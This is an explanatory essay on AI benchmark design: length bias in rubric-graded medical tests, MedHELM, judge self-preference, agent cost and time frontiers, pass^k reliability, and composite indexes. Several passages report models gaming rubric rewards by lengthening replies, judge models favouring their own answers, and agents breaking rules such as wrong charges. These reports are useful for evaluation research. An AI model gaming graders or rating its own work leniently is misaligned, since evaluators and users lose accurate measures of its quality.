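Most criteria give points for including something, so a longer reply has more chances to earn them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model's HealthBench replies grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters when it was trained to score well on rubrics. In a related analysis, longer replies met more of the criteria that required including something, but not more of those that required leaving something out. The paper treats this as a correlation and does not claim that length caused the gains.

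Evidence suggests that judges reward coverage rather than length itself. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) tested six judges outside HealthBench. Among answers to the same question, longer ones tended to score higher, with rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But two models had almost the same average scores, 0.875 and 0.868, even though one wrote answers 2.3 times as long. Training on rubrics need not lengthen answers either. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that such training cut the average answer from 683 tokens to 364.

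So padding alone probably earns little, but adding another relevant warning often does. A busy doctor may still prefer the answer without it. HealthBench Professional therefore adjusts each score for length. If s is the score on a scale of 0 to 1 and L is the number of characters in the reply, the formula is

adjusted score = s − c × (L − 2,000)

The constant c is 0.0000294 for HealthBench Professional, so each extra 1,000 characters lowers the score by about 2.9 points out of 100. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* also applies the formula to HealthBench Hard, with a constant of 0.0000784, or about 7.8 points per 1,000 characters. Readers can estimate the scores before adjustment from the rounded average lengths it gives.

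| Benchmark and model | Average length | Score before adjustment | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard: KMed-31B | 4,100 | about 42 | 25.3 |
| Hard: GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,700 | about 39 | 41.2 |
| Professional: KMed-31B | 4,400 | about 50 | 43.1 |
| Professional: GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,100 | about 62 | 59.1 |

On Hard, the adjustment turns KMed-31B's small lead into a 16-point deficit. The order on Professional stays the same because the constant is smaller there and GPT-5.6 Sol was already well ahead.

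The formula also adds points for replies under 2,000 characters. Taken literally, it would give an empty reply that met no criteria 15.7 points on Hard. The length penalty is linear, which only roughly reflects the burden of extra text on a reader. A clinician might well accept another 500 characters for a list of contraindications but not for a long introduction. Cruz and Rey-Blanco object that the penalty also applies to references and caveats, and suggest leaving references out of the character count and testing the formula with clinicians.

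They cut MDIA's average reply from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and its score with GPT-5.4 as the judge rose from 61.7 to 62.7. The lower length penalty alone should have added about 4.7 points, so the score before adjustment probably fell by three or four points. This casts doubt on their conclusion that the cut did not lose clinical content. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the reported score fell from 67.7 to 65.9.

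### Does the judge favour its own developer's models?

OpenAI wrote HealthBench, supplied the judge and tested its own models. OpenAI's main evidence for the judge is that it agrees with physicians about as often as they agree with each other. This does not rule out bias towards particular models, because the judge's mistakes could still favour one model.

Pombal and colleagues tested 12 judges on HealthBench. They compared each judge's scores with the majority decisions of five judges from different model families and corrected for how generous the judge was overall. GPT-5 overrated its own answers by 4.6 points out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B overrated its own by 10.9. GPT-5's lead over another model could easily be smaller than 4.6 points. Criteria with negative points were especially prone to this bias, which is worrying because they include the most dangerous faults.

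Not every judge favoured its own family. The OpenAI model gpt-oss-120B marked GPT-5 down by 2.0 points, and the Llama judges showed no strong preference for themselves or each other. The study did not include GPT-4.1, the original judge, so any effect it had on OpenAI's scores remains unknown.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) used a different test on 620 questions from practising US physicians. Eight models answered every question, then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each one. The bias for each answer is the average rank given by the other seven models minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the others ranked an answer fourth on average and its own model ranked it third, the bias is +1. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average, both with and without a rubric.

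More precise criteria alone would not fix this. Pombal and colleagues tested model judges on a programming benchmark where automatic tests determine whether code is correct. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own incorrect code as incorrect code from unrelated models. A panel of judges from several developers reduced the bias but did not remove it. The safest check is to have physicians grade a sample of the answers blind, especially if the leading models are only a few points apart.

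### MedHELM: starting from clinical work

MedHELM, which a team led by Stanford University developed from HELM, starts from the tasks people do in health care. In *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe working with a clinician to group 98 tasks from a published review into 21 subcategories and five categories. Then 29 clinicians from 14 specialties checked the scheme. They placed 96.7% of the subcategories in the intended category, rated the coverage 4.21 out of 5, and made 107 comments. The final version has 121 tasks in 22 subcategories and five categories: clinical decisions, clinical notes, communication with patients, research, and administration.

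The team then looked for benchmarks to cover every subcategory. Of the 37 in the suite, 19 already existed, five adapt existing data and 13 are new. Twelve of the new ones use health records. The team keeps 14 benchmarks private to protect patients and stop developers from training on the answers. Coverage is thin in 15 of the 22 subcategories, which have only one benchmark each.

Each benchmark has its own metric, usually an exact match with the reference answer for multiple-choice questions and calculations. For the 13 benchmarks with free-text answers, a jury of three language models rates accuracy, completeness and clarity from 1 to 5. The jury uses one rubric for a whole benchmark, whereas HealthBench's judge uses one for each question. Bedi and colleagues acknowledge that a separate rubric for each question could work better.

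The team checked the jury's scores against those of 20 clinicians, who rated 56 answers from two of the benchmarks. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if raters agree perfectly and close to 0 if their ratings have nothing in common. It was 0.47 between the jury and the clinicians, 0.43 among the clinicians, and 0.44 between the clinicians and BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer. With only 56 answers, differences this small are not good evidence that the jury agrees with clinicians more than BERTScore does, or more than clinicians agree with each other.

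### What MedHELM's cost figures show

MedHELM ranks models by mean win rate and also reports a plain average of the 37 scores. The table leaves out GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 0.58 and an average of 0.74.

| Model | Mean win rate | Average score | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.66 | 0.77 | $1,761 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.66 | 0.75 | $1,850 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.74 | $1,572 |
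| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.73 | $1,538 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.43 | 0.71 | $815 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.37 | 0.71 | $805 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.30 | 0.70 | $940 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.23 | 0.68 | $1,132 |

Bedi and colleagues highlight Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did almost as well as the leaders at a 15% lower cost. That compares it with DeepSeek R1, and it cost only 11% less than o3-mini. An earlier preprint by Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025), *MedHELM*, reported a 40% saving. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same rounded win rate as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and cost slightly less.

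The aggregation rule affects how attractive the cheaper models look. Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than half as much as o3-mini, and its average score was only 0.06 lower, a gap many hospitals might accept for routine work. It looks much weaker by win rate, at 0.43 against o3-mini's 0.66, because win rate ignores the size of each loss.

The cost estimates also differ from what a hospital would pay, because they include the jury's fees and assume that every answer has the maximum length allowed. A model that usually writes short answers would cost less than its estimate, possibly much less. All of these models are now old, so the method is more useful than the prices.

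### Explanation quality and domain fit

HealthBench divides explanation quality among several headings. Only 8% of its criteria fall under communication, and in the insulin example, explaining why the patient needs the drug counts towards accuracy instead. The communication score therefore misses part of what makes an explanation useful.

MedHELM rates clarity directly, but the ratings leave little room to distinguish models. Each judge's average clarity rating was between 4.74 and 4.97 out of 5, compared with 3.39 to 3.82 for completeness. If the three ratings count equally, clarity has a stated weight of about 12% in the overall average, but its effective weight is probably much lower. Neither benchmark tests whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its answer.

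HealthBench fits medicine well because physicians wrote criteria specific to each conversation. A reply to the woman with diabetes earns points for addressing her fear of needles, which a general rubric for accuracy and clarity might miss. MedHELM fits well because it covers a wide range of medical work, including billing codes, referrals and discharge instructions.

Bedi and colleagues criticise HealthBench for rewarding exhaustive, risk-averse replies, which they think suit an independent advice line better than an assistant to a clinician. Nigam Shah, the senior author of MedHELM, was more positive when HealthBench came out, telling Fierce Healthcare in *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* that the two benchmarks were "highly complementary" because HealthBench covers situations outside health systems. HealthBench Professional partly addresses the criticism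 by using clinicians' own requests and adjusting for length.

In MedHELM, all nine models scored lowest on administration, at 0.53 to 0.63, and most scored highest on communication with patients, at 0.76 to 0.89. Some of this gap may come from the metrics, because all five administrative benchmarks use exact scoring, while a jury grades much of the work on patient communication and can give partial credit.

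Second, Bedi and colleagues report that GPT-4o fell from the 80th percentile on general leaderboards to the 56th in medicine, and Gemini 2.0 Flash from the 86th to the 44th. The medical percentiles correspond to fifth and sixth place among nine models. The general percentiles cannot come from the same nine models, because no place out of nine gives 80 or 86. A model will have a lower percentile in a small group of strong models than in a longer list that includes weaker ones, even if it is just as good at medicine.

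### From graded answers to patients

A high score does not show that patients do better. HealthBench involves no patients who might follow the advice, misunderstand it or return later with new symptoms. Cruz and Rey-Blanco describe such benchmarks as technical proxies that cannot replace clinician-led trials or studies of real outcomes.

The comparison with physicians does not fill this gap. Inspect Evals reports HealthBench scores of 0.13 for physicians without AI, 0.48 for physicians who had replies from OpenAI's April 2025 models, and 0.49 for those models alone. Physicians who write brief replies will miss many criteria even if a patient would have learned enough from a short conversation with them. The last two scores are almost equal, which could mean that the physicians had little to add or that the rubrics did not reward what they changed.

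A hospital could learn more by randomly assigning some clinics to use the model and comparing errors, delays and return visits. It should also check whether clinicians can act on the advice. Cruz and Rey-Blanco cite a 2025 NHS evaluation in which a language model for medication safety detected every clinical issue but fully resolved only 46.9% of them. Its most common failure was applying guidelines without considering the patient's situation.

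## AI agents: success, cost and repeatability

Most of the tests so far grade a single answer, but an AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps. At each step it takes an action, such as running a command, clicking a button or editing a record, and uses the result to choose the next one. Srivastava (2026) points out in *CFAgentBench* that an agent changes the state of somebody's systems rather than just producing words as a chatbot does.

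The number of steps depends on both the agent and the task, so cost and time vary widely. In *UnityBench-Mini3D*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared 32 agents on the same game-development tasks. The cost per task differed by a factor of about 60, while scores differed by a factor of three at most. The same agent may also solve a task on one attempt and fail it on another, and a failed attempt can do damage. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card.

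### Building a Pareto frontier

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Princeton University hosts, plots accuracy against cost instead of combining them into one score. Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. The tests took 21,730 runs and cost about $40,000. For each benchmark, they marked which agents were on the Pareto frontier.

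To find the frontier, the evaluator sorts the agents from cheapest to most expensive, then goes down the list once and keeps each agent that scores higher than every cheaper one. For a frontier of score and time, the evaluator sorts the agents from fastest to slowest instead.

The table applies this to nine setups from *CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Every agent uses the same type of virtual machine. Timing runs from when the agent receives its instruction until it finishes or reaches a limit, so it excludes preparing the computer and grading the result. The scores come from 50 tasks in the OSWorld benchmark. The labels "low" to "max" are settings for how much the model reasons. The last two columns compare only these nine setups.

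| Setup | Score (%) | Seconds per task | Cost per task | On time frontier | On cost frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 61.8 | 74 | $0.01 | yes | yes |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6 | 85.9 | $0.39 | yes | no |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8 | 89.5 | $0.53 | yes | no |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 89.6 | 90.2 | $0.60 | no | no |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, medium | 75.6 | 118.9 | $0.02 | no | yes |
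| GPT-6 Astra, xhigh | 91.6 | 126.8 | $0.71 | yes | no |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6 | 127.1 | $0.11 | no | yes |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 91.6 | 136.0 | $0.66 | no | no |
| Kimi K3, max | 89.6 | 443.7 | $0.50 | no | no |

Astra at medium effort is on neither the cost frontier nor the time frontier, because Astra at low effort is faster, cheaper and more successful. No setup more expensive than Gemini 3.8 Flash is on the cost frontier, since none of them scores higher. Only the cheapest setup is on both frontiers, so a firm has to know whether it is short of time or money.

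A frontier, like mean win rate, counts any lead, however small. Gemini is off the time frontier because Astra at xhigh effort is 0.3 seconds faster, even though Astra costs more than six times as much. When Aggarwal and colleagues ran Astra at low effort five times, the standard deviation was 2.2 seconds for its average time and 1.8 points for its score. A lead of 0.3 seconds is therefore meaningless, and a lead of two points, which is one task out of 50, is only slightly more informative. Evaluators should mark near-ties instead of dropping the setup that narrowly lost.

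### What the frontiers look like

The setups on the frontier change when the tasks get harder. On OSWorld 2.0, which has longer tasks, only Astra setups are on the time frontier, and the best of them scores 76.9% in about 21 minutes per task. Gemini 3.8 Flash is still on the cost frontier, but at medium effort it scores only 59.9% for $2.91 per task, while Astra at high effort scores 75.0% for $7.39. A firm that chose Gemini for its OSWorld result would get worse results than it expected on long tasks.

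More reasoning can make an agent faster. Raising Gemini 3 Flash Preview from low to medium effort lifted its OSWorld score from 33.6% to 57.6% and cut its average time from 492 to 268 seconds. At low effort, it kept repeating actions that had failed, such as entering spreadsheet text through key combinations. Faster screenshots, however, can slow an agent down. When Aggarwal and colleagues cut the delay between an action and the next screenshot to a few milliseconds, Astra's average time at low effort rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds, because the screenshots often arrived before the program had opened the new window and the agent had to look again.

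Kapoor and colleagues found that, on average, less than a third of the models were on the frontier for a given benchmark. The most expensive model was on it for only one of the nine benchmarks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest, was on it for seven. More reasoning led to equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. These models are now old, but the method and the warning about price still apply.

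The harness matters as well as the model. In a test of web browsing, running the whole benchmark cost $171 with GPT-5 in one harness and $1,577 with Claude Sonnet 4 in another, and their accuracy differed by two percentage points. Each point on the frontier therefore represents a combination of model, harness and reasoning setting. The frontier also depends on prices. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier of accuracy and tokens for three of eight benchmarks, but on the frontier of accuracy and dollars for only one. Prices can change quickly, as when OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release. Publishing token counts alongside dollars lets readers update the frontier when prices change.

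UnityBench-Mini3D has 77 tasks in the game engine Unity, such as building a race track or making a wheel behave realistically, and 1,178 hidden tests that give partial credit. The frontier of score and cost is steep, and only four of the 32 setups are on it.

| Setup | Score (%) | Cost per task | Extra cost per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan 3 with Codely | 51.04 | $0.81 | – |
| GPT 5.6 Luna with Codex | 66.38 | $1.94 | $0.07 |
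| Grok 4.5 with Grok Build | 71.19 | $7.99 | $1.26 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol with Codex | 72.49 | $24.88 | $12.99 |

The best setup, GPT 5.6 Sol, scores 1.30 points more than Grok 4.5 but costs three times as much, at $24.88. One solved task out of 77 adds 1.30 points, and each agent attempted each task only once. GPT 5.6 Sol has a large lead on the 23 hard tasks, scoring 60.1 against 49.4, while Grok 4.5 is slightly ahead on the easy and medium ones. The higher price would be hard to justify by the average score alone, but a studio could sensibly buy both and use GPT 5.6 Sol only for hard tasks.

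### Succeeding every time

All these scores are averages, which don't show whether an agent can repeat a success. For that, evaluators use pass^k, the chance of success in all of k attempts. If p_i is the agent's chance of solving task i in one attempt, then over N tasks

pass^k = (p_1^k + p_2^k + … + p_N^k) / N

Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, which is ordinary accuracy when k = 1. The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task has a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 3%. Pass@5 is relevant if someone can reliably pick out the good attempt, as with code that has thorough tests. For a payroll that has to be right every week, the relevant measure is pass^5.

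Srivastava applied pass^k to construction finance with CFAgentBench, which imitates the accounting, email, payroll and banking software of a US building firm. After each run, a program compares the data with its earlier state to check whether the agent made the changes it should have and none that it shouldn't have. An agent that sends a payment fails the task, even if the payment is correct, because it should have prepared the payment for a person to approve.

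The best of three open-weight models succeeded in 67% of single attempts, but it succeeded on all five attempts (pass^5) for only 38% of the tasks. Its pass^5 would have been 67% if it had always solved the same tasks, and about 14% (0.67^5) if it had had a 67% chance on every task. The actual result lies between these. The tasks with five successes account for 38 of the 67 percentage points, so on the remaining 62% of tasks the model succeeded in slightly under half of its attempts, and a controller would have to check all of that work.

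Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. Srivastava had set it to zero, and attributes the remaining variation to the way servers run the model, which a firm can't fix by changing a setting. With only 40 tasks, the 38% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, but the drop from 67% is too large for sampling error alone to explain.

### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

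A success rate, even one measured over repeated runs, covers only part of what people mean by a reliable agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defines twelve metrics for them.

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on repeated runs; same mix of actions; same order of actions; same use of time and money |
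| Robustness | Share of accuracy kept when tools fail; when data formats change; when the instructions have different wording |
| Predictability | Calibration; whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails; a score combining the two |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a broken rule; severity of the violations |

Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the success rate over five runs of a task. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. An agent that always fails is therefore perfectly consistent, like model E with its wrong Doppler shift, but its pass^5 is zero.

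The combined predictability score is one minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that fails a task with a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.19 on that task. The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average and treat any decline in it as a hard constraint. They calculate it as

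safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of the violations)

If an agent deletes a customer's data in one task out of 100, and that violation has the maximum severity of 1, its safety score is 0.99. The lost 0.01 would barely change an average with three other dimensions, and 0.99 looks excellent even on its own. A firm that wants to ensure a minimum level of safety would therefore do better to limit the number of severe violations than to require a minimum safety score.

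The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing and handling files. In τ-bench, the agent serves airline customers. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over those 24 months. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, and recent models broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled tool failures well but could still do worse when an instruction was reworded. Princeton University's comment to NIST drew on an earlier version of this study and reported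 the same gap between accuracy and reliability.

The consistency formula may understate progress. A model that used to fail a hard task every time and now solves it half the time drops from 1 to 0 on that task. Once it solves the task nine times out of ten, its score rises to 0.64. Part of the flat trend on GAIA could therefore come from models that now solve difficult tasks about half the time. Reporting pass^5 as well would help, because it never falls when the chance of success rises. The study also used only one harness per benchmark, and its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than today's best.

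A firm needs a more reliable agent when no one checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but should not work alone.

### Putting a price on the trade-off

With a frontier, the buyer still has to choose between the options on it. The alternative is to decide what each gain is worth and calculate a single score. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) presents a platform that converts performance, speed, memory, fairness and robustness into points of performance and combines them into one score, the Dynascore. The platform tested models that classify text or answer questions, not agents, but its method would apply to cost and time as well.

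The calculation has four steps:

1. Turn each metric around, if necessary, so that more is better. Memory used becomes memory saved, which is 16 gigabytes minus the memory used.
2. Sort the models by performance. For each pair of neighbours, divide the gap in the other metric by the gap in performance.
3. Average these ratios. The result is the average marginal rate of substitution (AMRS), an estimate of how much of the metric is worth one point of performance.
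4. Divide each model's metric by its AMRS, then take a weighted mean.

As a formula, with w_M for the weight of metric M,

Dynascore = sum over metrics of w_M × (model's value of M) / AMRS(M)

The AMRS for performance itself is 1. By default, performance has half the weight and the other four metrics have one eighth each. Ma and colleagues avoided equal weights because they would favour tiny models that are fast but useless.

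The published results for sentiment analysis, where a model judges whether a text is positive or negative, are enough to calculate the rate for memory, using F1 as the measure of performance.

| Neighbours in performance | Gap in performance | Gap in memory (GB) | GB per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa and RoBERTa | 2.33 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| RoBERTa and T5 | 0.54 | 4.92 | 9.11 |
| T5 and ALBERT | 2.59 | 7.02 | 2.71 |
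| ALBERT and BERT | 1.90 | 4.00 | 2.11 |
| BERT and FastText | 15.39 | 4.35 | 0.28 |
| FastText and the baseline | 17.39 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| Average | | | 2.42 |

One point of performance is therefore worth 2.42 gigabytes. The same calculation for the other metrics gives scores within a point of the published Dynascores, and in the same order.

The second row has far more influence than the others because RoBERTa and T5 perform almost equally well, and dividing by the small difference of 0.54 inflates the ratio. Without that row, the average would be 1.08, and memory would count more than twice as much. Worse, there is no trade-off between these two models, since RoBERTa performs better and uses less memory. Ma and colleagues take the absolute value of each ratio, assuming that the memory gap shows how much more memory a gain in performance would have required if all else had been equal. They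 describe the result as a starting point for users to adjust.

At 2.42 gigabytes per point of performance, memory has little effect on the Dynascore. The models that use the most and least memory differ by 8 gigabytes, which is equivalent to 3.3 points of performance, or 0.4 points of Dynascore after applying the 12.5% weight. The stated weight is again a poor guide to the effective weight.

The baseline in the last row gives every text the most common label. Its F1 is 35.9, against 53.3 for FastText, but its Dynascore is higher (57.9 against 57.4). Dynaboard measures fairness and robustness by how often a prediction stays the same after a change of name, gender or spelling. The baseline ignores the text, so its predictions never change and it scores 100 on both. By the calculation above, this gives it an advantage of about 9 Dynascore points over FastText, slightly more than it loses on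 performance.

A more basic objection is that Dynaboard's rates come from the models that developers happened to build, and a hospital with one small server may value memory differently. The rates also change whenever someone adds a model, so an old model's score can change too. If two models are equally accurate, their ratio is undefined, and Dynaboard leaves out such pairs. Users can change the weights to update the ranking. When Ma and colleagues gave more weight to speed and memory, FastText rose from last place to third.

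Setting limits avoids the need for an exchange rate. *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (2022) calculates Dynascores for search systems, but also suggests fixing a maximum cost or delay and ranking the remaining systems by accuracy, or fixing a minimum accuracy and ranking by cost. Among the nine desktop setups, Astra at low effort ranks first under a 90-second limit, and Gemini 3.8 Flash ranks first under a $0.20 limit. Most firms would find it easier to set such a limit than to decide how many gigabytes of memory a point of accuracy is worth.

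### The option that no weighting selects

The Dynascore is a weighted sum, and weighted sums have a blind spot. Suppose three agents have these scores for accuracy and cheapness, with higher always better:

| Agent | Accuracy | Cheapness |
|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 90 |
| Y | 70 | 70 |
| Z | 90 | 60 |

All three are on the Pareto frontier, since Y is more accurate than X and cheaper than Z. With a weight of w on accuracy and 1 − w on cheapness, the weighted sums are

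X = 90 − 30w, Y = 70, Z = 60 + 30w

X beats Y whenever w is below 2/3, and Z beats Y whenever w is above 1/3. Every weight meets at least one of these conditions, so Y never ranks first. On a graph, Y lies below the straight line from X to Z, and the option with the highest weighted sum is always on the outer edge. However, a firm that requires at least 65 on both measures can only choose Y.

Missing Y is a mistake only if the firm cannot mix agents. If it sends half its tasks to X and half to Z at random, it averages 75 on both measures, which beats Y. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) uses this argument to justify drawing the frontier as a convex hull, the outer edge that includes all such mixtures. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard draws its frontiers the same way, so Y would not appear on them.

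The argument is sound for thousands of interchangeable tasks. It is weaker if the firm has to approve and maintain each agent separately. It is also weaker if each customer must get an accuracy of at least 65, rather than 65 on average, because half the customers would get X, which has an accuracy of 60.

Choosing an agent by task could do better than choosing at random. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimated what 21 models could achieve if each question went to the model most likely to answer it correctly. Across 16 benchmarks, this cut errors by an average of 54% compared with the best single model. That figure is an upper limit because nobody knows in advance which model is most likely to be right. Several of the researchers work for Martian, a company that sells this kind of model routing.

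### How much of the frontier do weighted sums miss?

Xie, He and colleagues (2026), in *Which Model for Which Role?*, counted how many frontier points weighted sums can select. One test used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles. One model planned the search and another carried it out. The researchers had ten candidates for each role and ran all 100 combinations on 200 questions. Fifteen combinations were on the frontier of quality and cost, but weighted sums could select only six of them.

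Yet those six preserve almost all of the frontier's hypervolume, which measures the range of score combinations that at least one option matches or beats. With two measures, each option covers a rectangle from zero to its scores, and the hypervolume is the total area covered by the rectangles, counting overlaps once.

With both axes scaled from 0 to 1, X covers a rectangle 0.6 wide on accuracy and 0.9 high, an area of 0.54. Y extends the covered area from 0.6 to 0.7 on accuracy at a height of 0.7, which adds 0.07. Z extends it from 0.7 to 0.9 at a height of 0.6, which adds 0.12. The total area, or hypervolume, is 0.73. Removing Y lowers it only to 0.72, because Z's rectangle also covers most of the area that Y added.

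On HotpotQA, leaving out the nine combinations that weighted sums cannot reach lowers the hypervolume by only 0.00066. On each of the eight benchmarks that Xie and colleagues studied, the reachable points kept more than 99.9% of the hypervolume. Weighted sums therefore represent the overall frontier well, and someone who wants a short list of varied options will lose little by using them.

A small loss of hypervolume can still matter to a particular buyer. Removing Y reduces hypervolume by only 0.01, but Y is the only option for a firm that needs 65 on both measures. The furthest missing combination on HotpotQA was 0.07 away on the researchers' scale, which could mean several points of quality. Zero cheapness on that scale is set just above the price of the most expensive combination, so two combinations that cost 1% and 3% of that price are less than 0.02 apart, even though one costs three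 times as much.

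## Two composite indexes: Artificial Analysis and Epoch

Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI each combine scores from many benchmarks into one number for a model's general ability. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, averages the scores using weights it chooses. Epoch AI instead uses the scores to estimate how difficult and how informative each benchmark is.

### The nine parts of the Intelligence Index

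Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, in use since November 2026, is a weighted mean of nine benchmarks in four categories worth 25% each.

| Category | Benchmark | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Works on business projects with many source files | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Runs office workflows across several apps | 5% |
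| | GDP.pdf | Answers questions on long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes the code of open-source projects | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Does software and system tasks by typed commands | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carries out research workflows by typed commands | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solves research-level physics problems | 10% |
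| General | AA-Omniscience | Answers factual questions on 42 topics | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answers 1,000 very hard exam questions | 10% |

The benchmarks differ greatly in size. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks, so consistently solving one more adds 0.21 points to the index, while one more right answer among the 3,000 AA-Omniscience questions adds about 0.003. The small benchmarks also contribute most of the uncertainty. With 70 tasks, the 95% margin on a score near 50% is about 12 points either way. That alone adds a margin of 1.8 points to the index, so a one-point lead means little.

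### A head-to-head rating inside a sum

AA-Briefcase does not produce a percentage. Model judges compare pairs of submissions for the quality of their analysis and their presentation. They also check each submission against a rubric, and Artificial Analysis converts the rubric results into simulated matches. The matches yield an Elo rating, a scale from chess on which the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one side wins:

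chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400))

On this scale, a model with a lead of 100 points should win 64% of its comparisons with the other model, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. To put the rating into a weighted mean, Artificial Analysis rescales it:

AA-Briefcase score = (Elo − 500) / 2000, limited to the range from 0 to 1

GPT-5.5 at medium effort has a fixed rating of 1000, which converts to a score of 0.25. At a weight of 15%, that score contributes 3.75 points to the index. Each additional 100 rating points adds 0.05 to the score and 0.75 points to the index.

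The divisor of 2000 is a choice, like the $10 at the zero point of the invented scorecard, and it keeps the effective weight of AA-Briefcase fairly low. On GDPval-AA v2, another test of office work, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Claude Fable 5 at 1818 in June and GPT-5.5 at its highest effort at 1531. A gap of that size means Fable 5 should win 84% of their comparisons. The same gap on AA-Briefcase would make a difference of 2.2 points in the index. If the index used the two win rates directly, 84% and 16%, the difference would be 10.2 points.

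Artificial Analysis freezes a model's rating for the index when it adds the model. Adding a new model therefore can't change the order of older ones, whereas adding model D did under mean win rate. The company may still change the formula as models improve, and a rating of 2500 already earns the maximum score.

### Strict rules inside a lenient average

Several of the nine benchmarks are much stricter than the index that combines them. Each task in AutomationBench-AA has objectives for the agent to achieve and guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and that the agent must not break. The score for a task is the share of objectives achieved, or 0 if the agent breaks any guardrail. For example, an agent that updates every customer record but also emails the wrong client scores 0.

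GDP.pdf has about 13 criteria per task, and an attempt counts only if it meets all of them. A model that met 12 of 13 in every attempt would average 92% on the criteria but score 0 on the benchmark. Artificial Analysis publishes both figures but uses the strict one in the index. FrontierCode is similarly strict about its blockers, and both Terminal-Bench suites require every test in a task to pass.

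These zeros have little effect on the overall mean. Suppose an agent achieves 90% of its objectives but breaks a guardrail in one task out of ten, regardless of the task's difficulty. Its AutomationBench-AA score falls from 90 to 81, but the index falls by only 0.45 points. Slightly better physics results would offset that. A firm that plans to connect an agent to its customer database should look at the guardrail failures themselves.

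AA-Omniscience separates two qualities that plain accuracy mixes. Its accuracy score has a weight of 10%, and its non-hallucination rate, which is one minus the hallucination rate, has a weight of 5%. In the table, the hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model does not answer correctly.

| Behaviour on 100 questions | Accuracy points | Non-hallucination points | Total |
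|---|---|---|---|
| 60 right, 40 wrong | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 50 right, 10 wrong, 40 declined | 5.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| All 100 declined | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Unlike an accuracy score, the split rewards a model for admitting ignorance. But it also gives the useless model in the last row half the points that perfect accuracy would earn. Multiplying the two rates, or requiring a minimum accuracy before the second rate counts, would prevent this.

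### How much of the Engineering Index is engineering?

Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for six fields, including law, medicine and engineering. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* explains that the weights reflect how often each capability appears in a field's real tasks. The table compares the Engineering Index with the main index.

| Component | Main index | Engineering Index |
|---|---|---|
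| Factual knowledge (AA-Omniscience) | 10%, all topics | 30%, engineering topics |
| Non-hallucination (AA-Omniscience) | 5% | – |
| Science (CritPt, Terminal-Bench-Science) | 25% | 20% |
| Reasoning (HLE-Diamond) | 10% | 20% |
| Agentic coding (Terminal-Bench, FrontierCode) | 25% | 15% |
| Agentic knowledge work (AA-Briefcase) | 15% | 15% |
| Office workflows and long documents | 10% | – |

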